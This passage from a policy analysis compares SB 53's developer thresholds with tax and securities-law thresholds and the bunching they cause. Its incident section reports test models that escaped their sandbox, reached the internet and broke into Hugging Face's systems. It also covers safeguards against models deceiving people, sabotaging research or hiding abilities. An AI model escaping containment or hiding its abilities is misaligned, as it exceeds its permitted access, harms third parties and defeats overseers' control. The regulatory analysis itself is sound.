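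Anthropic proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million shortly before Wiener adopted it. It also supported the final bill, partly because smaller companies "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". Its revenue was far above either threshold, so it gained no exemption, but it had other interests in the law. It already published a framework and detailed reports on its models, so the law added little to its costs, and it told lawmakers that rivals might otherwise cut back on safety to compete.

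The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, argued instead that the law should apply based on a model's risk, regardless of its developer's size. They cited DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. The Working Group agreed on this point, warning that company-level thresholds could miss important developers and catch huge firms in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

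The trade groups' members include large technology companies, which would benefit if their smaller rivals had the same duties. The groups argued that the law should cover more companies because small developers' models can be dangerous. But in the same letter, they tried to reduce what any company would have to do by asking for a 60-day period to correct violations, weaker disclosure rules and no special whistleblower protections. Their point about DeepSeek may still be right.

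Regulating companies rather than models makes more sense for risks that arise before release. A model under test can do damage before it has users or a model card, and only a duty on the company applies at that stage. Whistleblower protection and internal controls also apply to a company, whichever model it is training. Once a model's parameters are public, however, the developer's size doesn't affect what a stranger can do with it. SB 53 combines the two approaches, using a model threshold to determine which companies are covered and a company threshold to determine how much they must do.

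The law's definitions may change. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update them. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, and whether outsiders can check. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the state's approach for years. That report has links to the industry. One contributor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the Working Group and has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

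### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI, one of the richest developers covered by SB 53, faced the first public accusation under the law about five weeks after it took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

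At that level, the framework calls for safeguards in case the model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards. If that is true, OpenAI failed to follow its own framework, which SB 53 forbids.

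OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, based on substitute tests and the judgment of its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The company admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had explained its reading of the framework in the safety report released with the model.

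The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already scored highest in the world on tests of it. It added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and found no ambiguity. Encode sponsored SB 53 and the Midas Project supported it, so neither critic is neutral.

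Only the California attorney general's office can sue for the fines. The office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

OpenAI could afford safeguards that it had designed itself, and it can hardly have been ignorant of a rule that it wrote. The remaining explanations for noncompliance are an honest disagreement over wording, a convenient reading adopted to avoid the rule, and defiance. The timing counts against OpenAI, because it could have published a clearer framework with a short justification before the release, and the law would have protected it. But OpenAI disclosed its reading, which a company trying to hide a violation would be unlikely to do.

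The fine is too small to give a company much reason to be careful. A firm with annual revenue of 20 billion dollars takes in a million dollars every 26 minutes. Even if the attorney general were certain to find a violation and win the maximum of a million dollars, delaying a major release by a day to check that it complies would probably cost the firm more. Several violations could bring the total to several million, which hardly changes the comparison. Under the EU's rules, by contrast, a company with annual revenue of 20 billion euros could be fined 600 million.

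SB 53 also makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. A company can break the law by not pausing if its framework says "we will pause," but not if it says "we may consider pausing." SaferAI's graders reward the same firm wording that can get a company sued. This legal risk is a compliance cost separate from paperwork, and a company can avoid it by rewriting its framework. If other developers learn from the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, their next frameworks may contain fewer firm commitments.

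The state also has no systematic way to verify compliance, as Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI had published both the framework and the safety report. Nobody outside the company and the state could make such a complaint about the summaries of internal risks, which are confidential.

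### Break-ins that no one had to report

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing exploited a software flaw to escape their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had asked the models to hack during the test but not to leave it, according to KQED. Hugging Face discovered and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon afterward.

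Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the state considered the Hugging Face break-in to fall short of SB 53's reporting threshold. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Stolen parameters.** Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's parameters, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk materializes and does harm. The law defines such a risk by single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over 1 billion dollars of damage.
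- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The break-in killed or injured no one and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI had arguably lost control of its models, but loss of control alone doesn't meet the third definition.

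The July 2025 version of the bill might have led to a different answer. It would have required developers to report a loss of control that damaged property, including intangible property. A break-in to another company's servers could plausibly have counted, though OpenAI could have disputed that. Developers would also have had to report unauthorized access to a model's parameters, whether or not anyone was hurt, and the first time a model reached one of their own danger thresholds. Lawmakers narrowed the definitions to placate industry, and so lost information they would have wanted a year later.

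Expense doesn't explain this silence, since an incident report only has to contain a date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Companies would have wanted to avoid the consequences of disclosure. A report of a break-in may lead to lawsuits and investigations, and it shows customers that a company can't contain its own models. On 4 August, attorneys general from several states wrote to OpenAI about the incident, criticizing the company for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

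OpenAI disclosed the break-in without a legal duty to do so, and then asked for the law to require such disclosures. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), it proposed in August extending SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. The legislature had little time to act in the last days of its session.

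OpenAI may have had several motives for asking for more regulation. It had already been embarrassed, and a general duty would impose the same monitoring on its competitors. It had also paused some training for two weeks, which must have cost far more than any fine in SB 53. A Google DeepMind employee told Business Insider that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down, and doubted that xAI would ever do so voluntarily. If this is right, delay could deter even a trailing developer with billions of dollars, and neither a subsidy nor a revenue threshold would help.

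### Capable open-weight models below the line

The risk from the exemption depends on how dangerous the exempt models are. Epoch AI's short list of models above 10^26 operations includes none from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax or Mistral, the best-known developers of open-weight models outside the United States. Training DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth of that many operations. Yet some of these developers' models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, reportedly rival larger American models. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, says open models are only months behind closed ones. OpenAI competes with these models and benefits if governments fear them, but the trade groups and the Working Group had made the same point about DeepSeek a year earlier.

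Alibaba's revenue is many times the revenue threshold, so it is outside the law only because it falls below the compute threshold. Zhipu could fall below both thresholds, because its ambitious revenue target for the end of 2026 won't affect its status until 2027. A small American company that fine-tunes someone else's giant model also appears to be exempt, because the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself used.

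Six of the Seoul signatories had not published a framework by the Paris summit, and none of them has a model on Epoch AI's list. So California mostly imposed the duty on companies that had already accepted it and left out the holdouts. The law is still useful because the companies it covers can no longer quietly abandon their frameworks.

Cheaper training will widen the gap. Suppose a dangerous ability needs 3 × 10^26 operations today, and better methods cut that requirement by two-thirds every year. The table uses the same chip price as before.

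| Years from now | Operations needed | Cost of the training run | Above California's line? | Above the EU's 10^25 line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10^26 | €336 million | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1 × 10^26 | €112 million | No, exactly on it | Yes |
| 2 | 3.3 × 10^25 | €37 million | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | €12 million | No | Barely |

The leading companies would keep training larger models and remain covered. But after a year, any developer could reproduce the ability without being required to test for it, and after three years a small start-up could afford to do so.

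If falling chip prices cut the cost of computing to a quarter of today's, a run of 10^26 operations would cost 28 million euros, and more start-ups would cross the compute line. Those below the revenue line would fall in the middle group, where they would have to publish seven facts but could not be fined for leaving them out. Almost nobody needs the revenue exemption now, but it will matter more as computing gets cheaper.

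The legislature found in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary. One option would be to lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations. By The Future Society's figures, testing a model of that size would add only about 5 percent to the cost of the training run. Applying the law to developers abroad would be harder, because California, like the EU, can do little to a company with few assets within its reach.

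### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York and Illinois have followed California with their own laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarizes as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed a reduced version in December. The first version set a training-cost threshold of 100 million dollars, or 5 million for distilled models. CSIS suspects that DeepSeek was the reason for the lower threshold. The final law uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and 500 million dollars in annual revenue, so it exempts the same cheap but capable models as California's does.

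New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days. Both states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life. But New York's bill lost its audits and whistleblower protections before it reached the governor. Without those protections, a state that cannot inspect companies has one fewer way to learn that a company has ignored its framework.

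Unlike California's law, Illinois's SB 315 requires an independent third-party audit, though it copies California's deadlines for reporting incidents. OpenAI's support for the law, reported by The Next Web, undermines the idea that audits are too expensive for the largest companies. The auditors also have legal duties. A company that operates in both states may need one audit and can show it to anyone, so the Illinois requirement could partly replace the one that California dropped.

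Illinois will also test the cost argument better than California can. If large developers obtain the evaluations on time, cost was not the obstacle. If some don't, the most likely reasons will be a shortage of evaluators or an unwillingness to let outsiders inspect the company, since any developer with hundreds of millions in revenue could afford the evaluations.

President Trump's administration has opposed state regulation of AI. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a light federal law that would override them. The administration's own measures have been voluntary. In June 2026 it created a scheme for companies to give the government access to models before release, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

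On 29 September 2026, Trump and six large companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that the six, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The companies were willing to accept within three months a kind of scrutiny that California's lawmakers had first postponed to 2030 and then removed. But a company that hires no auditor, or a lenient one, would not be breaking the law.

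## Tax: small firms and the VAT registration threshold

California's thresholds are too new, and too few developers are near them, to show how companies behave when growth brings new duties. Tax thresholds have existed for decades, and tax offices hold records on hundreds of thousands of firms just above and below them. Economists have used these records to find out whether small firms that stay under a threshold are avoiding the tax, the paperwork or the risk of an audit.

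### How value-added tax works

Value-added tax (VAT) is a sales tax that every firm in a supply chain helps collect. Each firm adds VAT to its prices, deducts the VAT it paid on its own purchases, and sends the difference to the tax office. For example, at a rate of 20 percent, a carpenter buys wood for €100 plus €20 VAT and sells a table for €300 plus €60 VAT. The carpenter owes €40, which is 20 percent of the €200 of value the carpenter added.

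Most countries excuse firms with low annual sales from registering for VAT. An exempt firm doesn't charge VAT or file VAT reports, but it can't reclaim the VAT on what it buys. Governments accept the lost revenue because a tiny firm would pay little, while registering it would create paperwork for both the firm and the tax office. Among the countries in the studies below, Sweden had no threshold at the time, Finland's was €8,500 of annual sales until the end of 2015, and Britain's had reached £85,000 by 2019.

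### How economists measure bunching

A firm whose sales cross the VAT threshold takes on the tax and the paperwork at once, which gives it a reason to stay just below. To measure how many firms bunch there, economists sort firms into narrow bins by annual sales and count the firms in each bin. They then fit a smooth curve through the counts, leaving out the bins near the threshold, to estimate how many firms each bin would hold if the threshold didn't exist.

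Suppose the threshold is €10,000 and each bin is €100 wide. The curve predicts 1,000 firms in each of the ten bins just below the line, or 10,000 in total, but the tax office counts 13,000. The bunching estimate is

(13,000 − 10,000) / 1,000 = 3

The extra firms would fill three ordinary bins.

Economists can also infer the cost of compliance from these counts. The 3,000 extra firms must have come from above the line, so the bins there hold too few. Economists add up the missing firms from the line upward until the total reaches 3,000. Suppose that happens at €12,500. A firm that would otherwise have sold €12,500 is then the largest one to hold itself back, and it should be roughly indifferent between staying below the line and crossing it. Staying below reduces its sales by €2,500. If it would have spent €500 of that on materials and owed €500 in VAT, the owner gives up €1,500 a year, so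 avoiding the paperwork must be worth about that much to the owner.

This method probably overstates the cost, because an owner who sells less usually works less too, and the free time is worth something.

Firms also tend to cluster at round numbers such as €5,000 where no rule applies, so a cluster at a threshold has to be clearly larger than those to show that firms are responding to the rule. This would make bunching by AI developers harder to detect, since 10^23 and 10^25 operations are themselves round numbers. Measuring bunching also requires thousands of firms, and only a few hundred models are known to exceed 10^23 operations.

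### Finland: the tax or the paperwork?

Finnish firms bunched heavily below €8,500, but they could have been avoiding either the tax or the paperwork. Harju, Matikka and Rauhanen (2019), in *Compliance costs vs. tax incentives*, separated the two motives by using reforms that changed one and then the other. The figures here come from an earlier version of their study, *The Effects of Size-Based Regulation on Small Firms* (2016), which used tax records from 2000 to 2013. About 90 percent of these businesses had a single owner, and over half of the owners had a personal taxable income below €10,000.

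Before 2004, a firm whose sales passed the registration threshold owed VAT on all its sales, including the first €8,500. A relief scheme introduced that year phased in the tax. In 2010 the government let firms with sales under €25,000 file a VAT report once a year instead of every month, and claim the relief by ticking a box instead of filling in a separate form.

| Period | VAT owed on €10,000 of sales, with nothing to deduct | Paperwork | Bunching |
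|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | €2,200 | Monthly reports | 3.63 |
| 2004–2009 | About €250 | Monthly reports, separate form for the relief | 3.42 |
| 2010–2013 | About €250 | Annual report, one box to tick for the relief | 2.08 |

Cutting the tax by almost nine-tenths barely reduced the bunching of firms just below the VAT threshold, and the small drop could easily be due to chance. Harju and colleagues calculate that the bunching estimate should have fallen to about 0.9 if firms had been staying below the threshold to avoid the tax. Simpler paperwork reduced bunching by two-fifths.

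Low initial take-up of the relief weakens the comparison. Before the 2010 reform, only about 30 percent of firms just above the threshold claimed it, and owners who had never heard of the tax cut couldn't respond to it. The reform raised that share to about 60 percent, so some of the later drop in bunching may be a delayed response to the lower tax.

Finland's VAT cut for hairdressers provides a test without this problem, because they didn't have to apply for it. Finland cut their rate from 22 to 8 percent between 2007 and 2011 but left beauty salons at the full rate. Bunching fell slightly in both trades, and no more among hairdressers than among salons, though the margin of error is too wide to rule out a moderate effect.

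Harju and colleagues also looked at firms that had registered before they had to. These firms already filed VAT reports, so crossing the threshold changed only their tax, and they didn't bunch at all. But they had chosen to register, and may have cared less about the tax than other firms did. The paperwork explanation fits all of these results, though the tax may still account for a small part of the bunching.

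Having to start filing seems to have mattered more to firms than how often they filed. From 2010, firms had to report quarterly once their sales passed €25,000 and monthly once they passed €50,000, but firms did not cluster below either amount. Owners seem to have been avoiding the initial work of learning the rules, changing their invoices and perhaps hiring an accountant.

Harju and colleagues put the cost of VAT paperwork at about €1,600 a year, roughly double the €600 to €800 that surveys usually find. Some of the difference may reflect the value of the owners' free time. For a firm at the threshold, even €700, the middle of the survey range, is 8 percent of sales, and €1,600 is 19 percent.

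The common view is right about these very small firms, because a mostly fixed administrative cost changed their behavior. But they avoided the rule without breaking it, so a count of violations would have missed them.

### Britain: exempt firms that register anyway

The same paperwork is a much smaller burden relative to sales when the threshold is higher. The British threshold was worth around €100,000 when Harju and colleagues wrote, so a cost of €1,600 would be less than 2 percent of sales for a firm just reaching it. Liu, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, therefore expected filing costs to matter less in Britain than in Finland. They studied nearly a million companies between 2004 and 2015, and focused on the tax itself and on who a firm's customers were.

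The British study found a bunching estimate of 1.36, using bins £1,000 wide. This means there were as many extra firms as would normally be found in a £1,360 range of sales, which is about 2 percent of the threshold. The Finnish estimate for the whole period was 3.0 with €100 bins, equivalent to a €300 range, or 3.5 percent of the threshold. Part of the gap arises because the British study covers only incorporated companies, and Finnish corporations bunched less than sole traders.

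On average, 43 percent of the companies below the threshold had registered for VAT although they didn't have to.

Suppose two companies each have £60,000 of sales, neither has to register for VAT, and the VAT rate is 20 percent. One makes parts for larger manufacturers and spends £30,000 a year on materials, plus £6,000 VAT. If it registers, it gets the £6,000 back. It must add VAT to its prices, but its customers can reclaim that, so they don't mind. The other company cuts hair and spends £6,000 on supplies, plus £1,200 VAT. Its customers can't reclaim VAT, so if it registers and competition keeps it from raising its prices, it owes £10,000 of its £60,000 in VAT and gets only £1,200 back. Before the cost of paperwork, registering gains the parts maker £6,000 and costs the hairdresser £8,800.

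The companies behaved much as this example predicts. Firms were more likely to register by choice if they had high input costs, sold mostly to other businesses or faced little competition. Each trait raised the chance by 4 or 5 percentage points for a firm one standard deviation (a typical distance) from the average. When Liu and colleagues compared each firm only with itself in other years, the effect of selling to businesses disappeared. This doesn't weaken the finding much, because they measured customers by industry, and an industry's mix of customers changes little from year to year.

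Bunching followed the opposite pattern. Among companies that seemed unlikely to register by choice, estimated bunching was about 0.5 for the quarter of them that sold least to consumers and 1.4 for the quarter that sold most.

Some of the 43 percent may never have got round to deregistering after their sales fell. But almost half of the companies that were registered below the threshold in 2004 were still registered below it three years later, and further tests by Liu and colleagues suggest that inertia was only part of the reason.

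In the decision rule, these firms had a large B. A small AI company that sells to hospitals or banks may resemble the parts maker, because its customers need its documentation to meet their own duties. A company that offers its app directly to the public is more like the hairdresser. An exemption would then change little for the first company and would mostly release developers whose customers don't ask for proof of safety.

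### Denmark: who else reports the income

Neither study measured the chance of getting caught, the p in the decision rule. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in Denmark that varied it at random. The experiment covered a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Because the audits and letters were assigned at random, they must have caused any later differences between the groups.

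The audits uncovered almost no cheating on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had already reported. They found substantial cheating on income that only the taxpayer reported, such as earnings from self-employment. An audit or a threatening letter led people to declare more self-reported income the next year, but had no effect on income reported by third parties, because people were already declaring nearly all of it.

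This helps explain why fewer people cheat than Allingham and Sandmo's model predicts. For most income, the chance of an audit understates the chance of being caught. A worker who leaves out a salary that the employer has reported will almost certainly be caught, even if no inspector opens the file. The Danish tax authority catches people mainly by matching records, so it needs audits only for income that nobody else reports.

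Honesty alone poorly explains the difference, since people who were equally subject to the law reported their self-reported income more truthfully when they expected an inspector. Paperwork doesn't explain it at all, because writing down the true figure takes no longer than writing down a false one.

AI regulators mostly rely on what developers report about themselves, much as a tax office relies on what self-employed people report. The closest equivalent to an employer's wage report would be a cloud company's report to the regulator of how much computing time a customer had rented. Such reports would show which customers had probably crossed a compute threshold, but not whether they had run their safety tests honestly, and they would miss developers that own their chips.

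### Spain: staying out of the inspectors' sight

Spain's €6 million revenue threshold changes the chance that tax evasion is detected but not the tax rules. The country's Large Taxpayers Unit monitors firms that report more than this amount and devotes more resources to verifying their transactions (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, *Heterogeneous responses to effective tax enforcement*). Using the accounts that Spanish firms must file with a public registry, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found in *Under the Radar* that firms bunched just below €6 million to avoid this stricter enforcement.

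The bunching was stronger in industries whose transactions leave a longer paper trail. This fits a fear of detection, because extra inspectors are most useful when they have invoices to compare. A closely monitored firm probably also spends more on accountants, so being above the line may raise its compliance costs a little. But Harju and colleagues, summarizing an earlier version of the Spanish study, report that evasion drove the effect, and that Spanish firms did not bunch at a point where the corporate tax rate rose.

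A firm with €6 million in revenue can afford to fill in its tax return. The Spanish case therefore resembles that of the large AI companies that published training-data summaries only as fines became possible. Neither an exemption nor a subsidy would have changed the Spanish firms' behavior.

The Finnish and Spanish researchers' recommendations are compatible, because a duty and its supervision can have separate thresholds. Harju and colleagues wanted a much higher VAT threshold, while *Under the Radar*, according to its abstract, estimates substantial welfare gains from extending strict monitoring to smaller businesses. Concentrating inspectors on the largest firms gives medium-sized ones a reason to look small. A government could excuse the smallest developers from writing documents and still check that everyone else's are truthful.

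### Shrinking in fact or on paper

A firm can stay below the VAT threshold by selling less, hiding some of its sales, or splitting into several smaller firms. Harju and colleagues looked for evidence of each. A Finnish firm that hid sales would still want to report its wages and other expenses, since these reduce its income tax, so it would look too big for the sales it reported. Firms just below the threshold didn't show this pattern. Their equity was about the same as that of firms just above it, their wages were slightly lower, and their other expenses were clearly lower. On the whole, owners just below the threshold didn't have more firms than those just above it, though some owners of partnerships and corporations did appear to split their businesses.

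The remaining explanation is that most of them really sold less, and their growth supports this. Between 2005 and 2013, Finnish firms just below the threshold had no sales growth on average, while comparable firms in Sweden, which had no threshold, grew by 10 to 15 percent a year. Nearly a quarter of the firms in the €1,000 band just below the Finnish threshold were in the same band a year later, compared with about a tenth in nearby bands. A little of the bunching may still be evasion, because the test can't detect an owner who keeps both the sales and the costs of some jobs off the books.

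Larger firms have more ways to appear smaller than they are. Harju and colleagues cite Onji's 2009 study of Japan, where large firms split into smaller companies after the government introduced VAT with a threshold. They also cite a study by Best and colleagues of Pakistani firms that bunched mainly through evasion.

| Country | Threshold | What crossing it brings | How firms stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
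| Finland | €8,500 of sales | VAT and its paperwork | Mostly by selling less |
| Britain | £58,000 to £81,000 of turnover | VAT and its paperwork | Unclear; some probably underreport |
| Japan | About $3.3 million of sales | Full VAT duties | Splitting into smaller firms |
| Spain | €6 million of revenue | Closer monitoring | Mostly by misreporting |

In Britain, Liu and colleagues found suggestive signs of underreported turnover but had no way to divide the bunching between real and false reductions.

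The difference between staying small and only appearing small matters even more for AI thresholds than for tax. When a hairdresser turns customers away, the economy loses something, whereas false reporting mainly costs the government revenue. With a safety rule, the harm comes from false or clever reporting. A developer that trains a smaller model to stay under 10^25 operations has probably built a less dangerous one. If it instead matches a larger model's ability through distillation, or reports the lowest figure that the EU's 30 percent margin of error allows, the danger is the same but the duty no longer applies. Judging by the tax evidence, small companies are more likely to train smaller models, while larger ones, with lawyers and accountants, are more likely to use distillation or the margin of error.

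### Moving the threshold

Governments can respond to bunching by raising the threshold. Britain raised its threshold from £58,000 in 2004 to £81,000 in 2014 to keep up with inflation, and Liu and colleagues found that firms bunched sharply below the current threshold in every year. A higher threshold frees the firms that were holding back to stay below the old one, but other firms start holding back to stay below the new one.

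Exempting small firms can still be worthwhile. Harju and colleagues estimated that the best threshold for Finland was about €40,000, where a €1,600 filing cost would be only 4 percent of sales. This estimate assumes that cost, so the best threshold would be lower if the lower costs found in surveys are more accurate. In 2016, Finland raised its threshold to only €10,000.

The best threshold also depends on who the exempt firms sell to. Suppose an exempt carpenter sells a table to a shop for €200 without VAT, and the shop sells it for €300 plus €60 VAT. The shop has no VAT to deduct for the table, so the government still collects the full €60. If the carpenter sells directly to the public, the government collects no VAT on the carpenter's own work. This is why Liu and colleagues find that the best threshold is higher when small firms sell more to other businesses. An exemption for small AI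 developers would likewise do less harm where a larger company has to test the finished product anyway, provided that company can get the information it needs from the exempt developer.

Raising a threshold takes firms out of the system, while simplifying the duty makes it easier for them to stay in. VATT's *VAT turnover threshold keeps firms small*, a summary from the Finnish research institute where Harju works, recommends both. It suggests that the tax office could grant small firms the VAT relief automatically. After the 2010 reform let firms file annually and claim the relief by ticking a box, the share of exempt firms that registered by choice rose from 45 to 55 percent.

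## Finance: the audit exemption for small listed companies

The Finnish firms that stayed below the VAT threshold were mostly avoiding paperwork. Small companies on American stock exchanges have a similar threshold, but those that cross it must also have an outside auditor check the systems that keep their accounts accurate. This makes the audit threshold a closer parallel to AI safety rules, which also raise the question of whether small developers should have to let an outsider check their work.

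### What section 404 requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 covers internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch errors and fraud in its accounts. For example, a company may require one employee to approve a payment and another to send it, so that no one can pay themselves unnoticed.

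Section 404 has two main parts, described in *Internal Controls* (2013), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Under 404(a), managers must assess their company's controls every year and publish the result. Under 404(b), an independent auditor must then report on whether the controls work, which accountants call attestation. The first is like an AI developer's own risk assessment, and the second is like an evaluation by outsiders.

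Whether a company needs attestation has depended mainly on its public float, the value of the shares not held by insiders such as directors and large controlling shareholders. If a company has 10 million shares and insiders own 4 million, its float is $72 million at a share price of $12, just under the original threshold of $75 million. At $13, its float is $78 million, which is over the threshold even if nothing about the business has changed. The float is measured once a year, using the share price on the last business day of the second fiscal quarter.

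### From a delay to a permanent exemption

The 2002 law applied to small companies too, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, began by giving them more time to comply.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2002 | The law applies section 404 to listed companies of every size |
| May 2003 | The SEC gives companies with a float under $75 million until 2005 to comply |
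| 2004–2006 | The SEC postpones their deadline four more times |
| 2007 | Their managers must start assessing controls, but attestation is still on hold |
| 2010 | The Dodd-Frank Act makes the exemption from attestation permanent |
| 2012 | The JOBS Act exempts newly listed companies with revenue under $1 billion for up to five years |
| 2020 | The SEC also exempts companies with revenue under $100 million, if their float is under $700 million |
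| May 2026 | The SEC proposes exempting every company with a float under $2 billion |

The permanent exemption covered about 5,500 companies in 2010, or 61 percent of all public companies. They still had to assess their own controls.

The repeated postponements probably encouraged companies to stay small. As Gao, Wu and Zimmerman point out in the study described below, each delay raised hopes of another, or of a permanent exemption. A company that crossed the threshold would have found it hard to go back, because until December 2005 it had to get both its float and its revenue below 25 million dollars for two years in a row. Any government that delays an AI rule for small developers may create the same incentive, even if it intends to apply the rule eventually.

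### Companies just above the line

The postponement created a natural experiment, because companies with a float of 80 million dollars had to comply in 2004 while similar companies with 70 million did not. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared the two groups using a method called regression discontinuity. The method assumes that companies close to the cutoff differ only in which side they fall on, so any sudden difference at the cutoff comes from the rule.

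The assumption fails if companies can choose which side of the threshold they fall on. A company with messy accounts might try harder to stay below it, so the companies above would have tidier accounts than average even if the rule had not improved them. Iliev therefore used each company's float in 2002, before it could have reacted to the rule, to predict which side it would be on in 2004.

Section 404 raised audit fees by 98 percent. It also made companies report earnings more conservatively. In Iliev's early draft, discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgment rather than cash received, fell by 8.8 million dollars. The same draft, whose abstract appears in Sequence Inc.'s *Audit fees and Sarbanes-Oxley* (2007), estimated average annual audit fees at 370,700 dollars without the rule and 882,300 dollars with it. The difference is about 0.7 percent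 of the float of a company just over the exemption threshold.

The law's supporters wanted companies to report earnings more conservatively, since the scandals had involved inflated profits. But Iliev found that complying reduced the market value of small companies on balance, so their shareholders seem to have thought the better accounts were worth less than they cost.

The estimate comes from the year when complying with the rule cost the most. Many companies had neglected their controls for years and had to repair them all at once, and qualified auditors were scarce. Iliev's figures therefore reflect the cost of starting to comply in a hurry better than the cost of continuing. Evaluators would probably be scarce too if governments suddenly required outside evaluations of AI models, because few organizations can do them.

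### Companies that kept themselves small

In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009), Gao, Wu and Zimmerman studied what companies below the exemption threshold did to stay there. They measured the gap between exempt companies and companies that already had to comply, all worth no more than $150 million, and compared the gap in 2003–2005 with the gap in 1999–2001, before the law existed. This removes the effect of lasting differences between small and slightly larger companies.

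The table gives results from the 2008 version of the study. Each change is relative to what the comparison groups would predict.

| What exempt companies did | Change | Average for the whole sample |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed below $75 million the next year | 8.5 percentage points more likely | 77% |
| Made acquisitions | 2.2 points less likely | 9.8% |
| Paid cash to shareholders | 1.9 points more likely, plus 3.2 more if their float was at least $45 million | 9.8% |
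| Cut investment | By 3.3% of total assets, among those with a float of at least $45 million | Almost no change |
| Reduced the number of shares held by outsiders | By about 4%, among those with a float of at least $45 million | |
| Announced bad news in the quarter before the test date | Its share of all good and bad news was 29 points higher | 22% |
| Reported higher earnings in that quarter | 5.4 points less likely | 51% |

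Several effects were strongest among companies closer to the line, as expected if they were trying to avoid crossing it. The acquisition result is only marginally significant, and the news result is based on 175 observations. There was no reliable change in how often companies sold new shares.

Companies can pay a dividend without harming anyone, but timing bad news to push down the share price misleads investors. Exempt companies' earnings also rose more than usual in the quarter after the test date, which suggests that some had moved profits from one quarter to the next. If so, a rule meant to make accounts more honest gave companies just below its threshold a reason to distort theirs. An AI company could similarly choose tests on which its model looks weak, one of the ways to avoid rules that Yew and colleagues predicted.

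Managers might want to avoid an audit because they believe it costs shareholders more than it is worth, or because they don't want anyone looking closely at how they run the company. Gao and colleagues didn't try to separate these motives. Dharmapala (2016), in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*, tried to do so by excluding companies whose managers are hard to remove, for instance because insiders hold shares with extra votes. Those managers should have the most to hide and the most power to hide it, but the remaining companies still bunched just below the exemption threshold. Cost therefore seems to be a large part of the explanation.

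Dharmapala collected the float by computer from about 161,000 annual filings. Between 2003 and 2015, he found 257 more observations with floats between 66 and 75 million dollars than the 1,334 he would have expected without the rule, a surplus of 19 percent. Many of the extra companies had floats between 69 and 71 million, well below the 75 million threshold. They probably wanted a safety margin because they couldn't fully control their share price on the test date. Developers can control training compute much more precisely, so they could stop just short of a compute threshold.

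### The price of avoiding the rules

As with Finnish VAT, economists can estimate what a rule costs from how far firms go to avoid it. In *Regulatory costs of being public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) found that companies bunched below three thresholds. These were the 75-million-dollar threshold, an older one at 25 million for simpler disclosures, and the 700-million-dollar float at which a newly listed company loses its special treatment.

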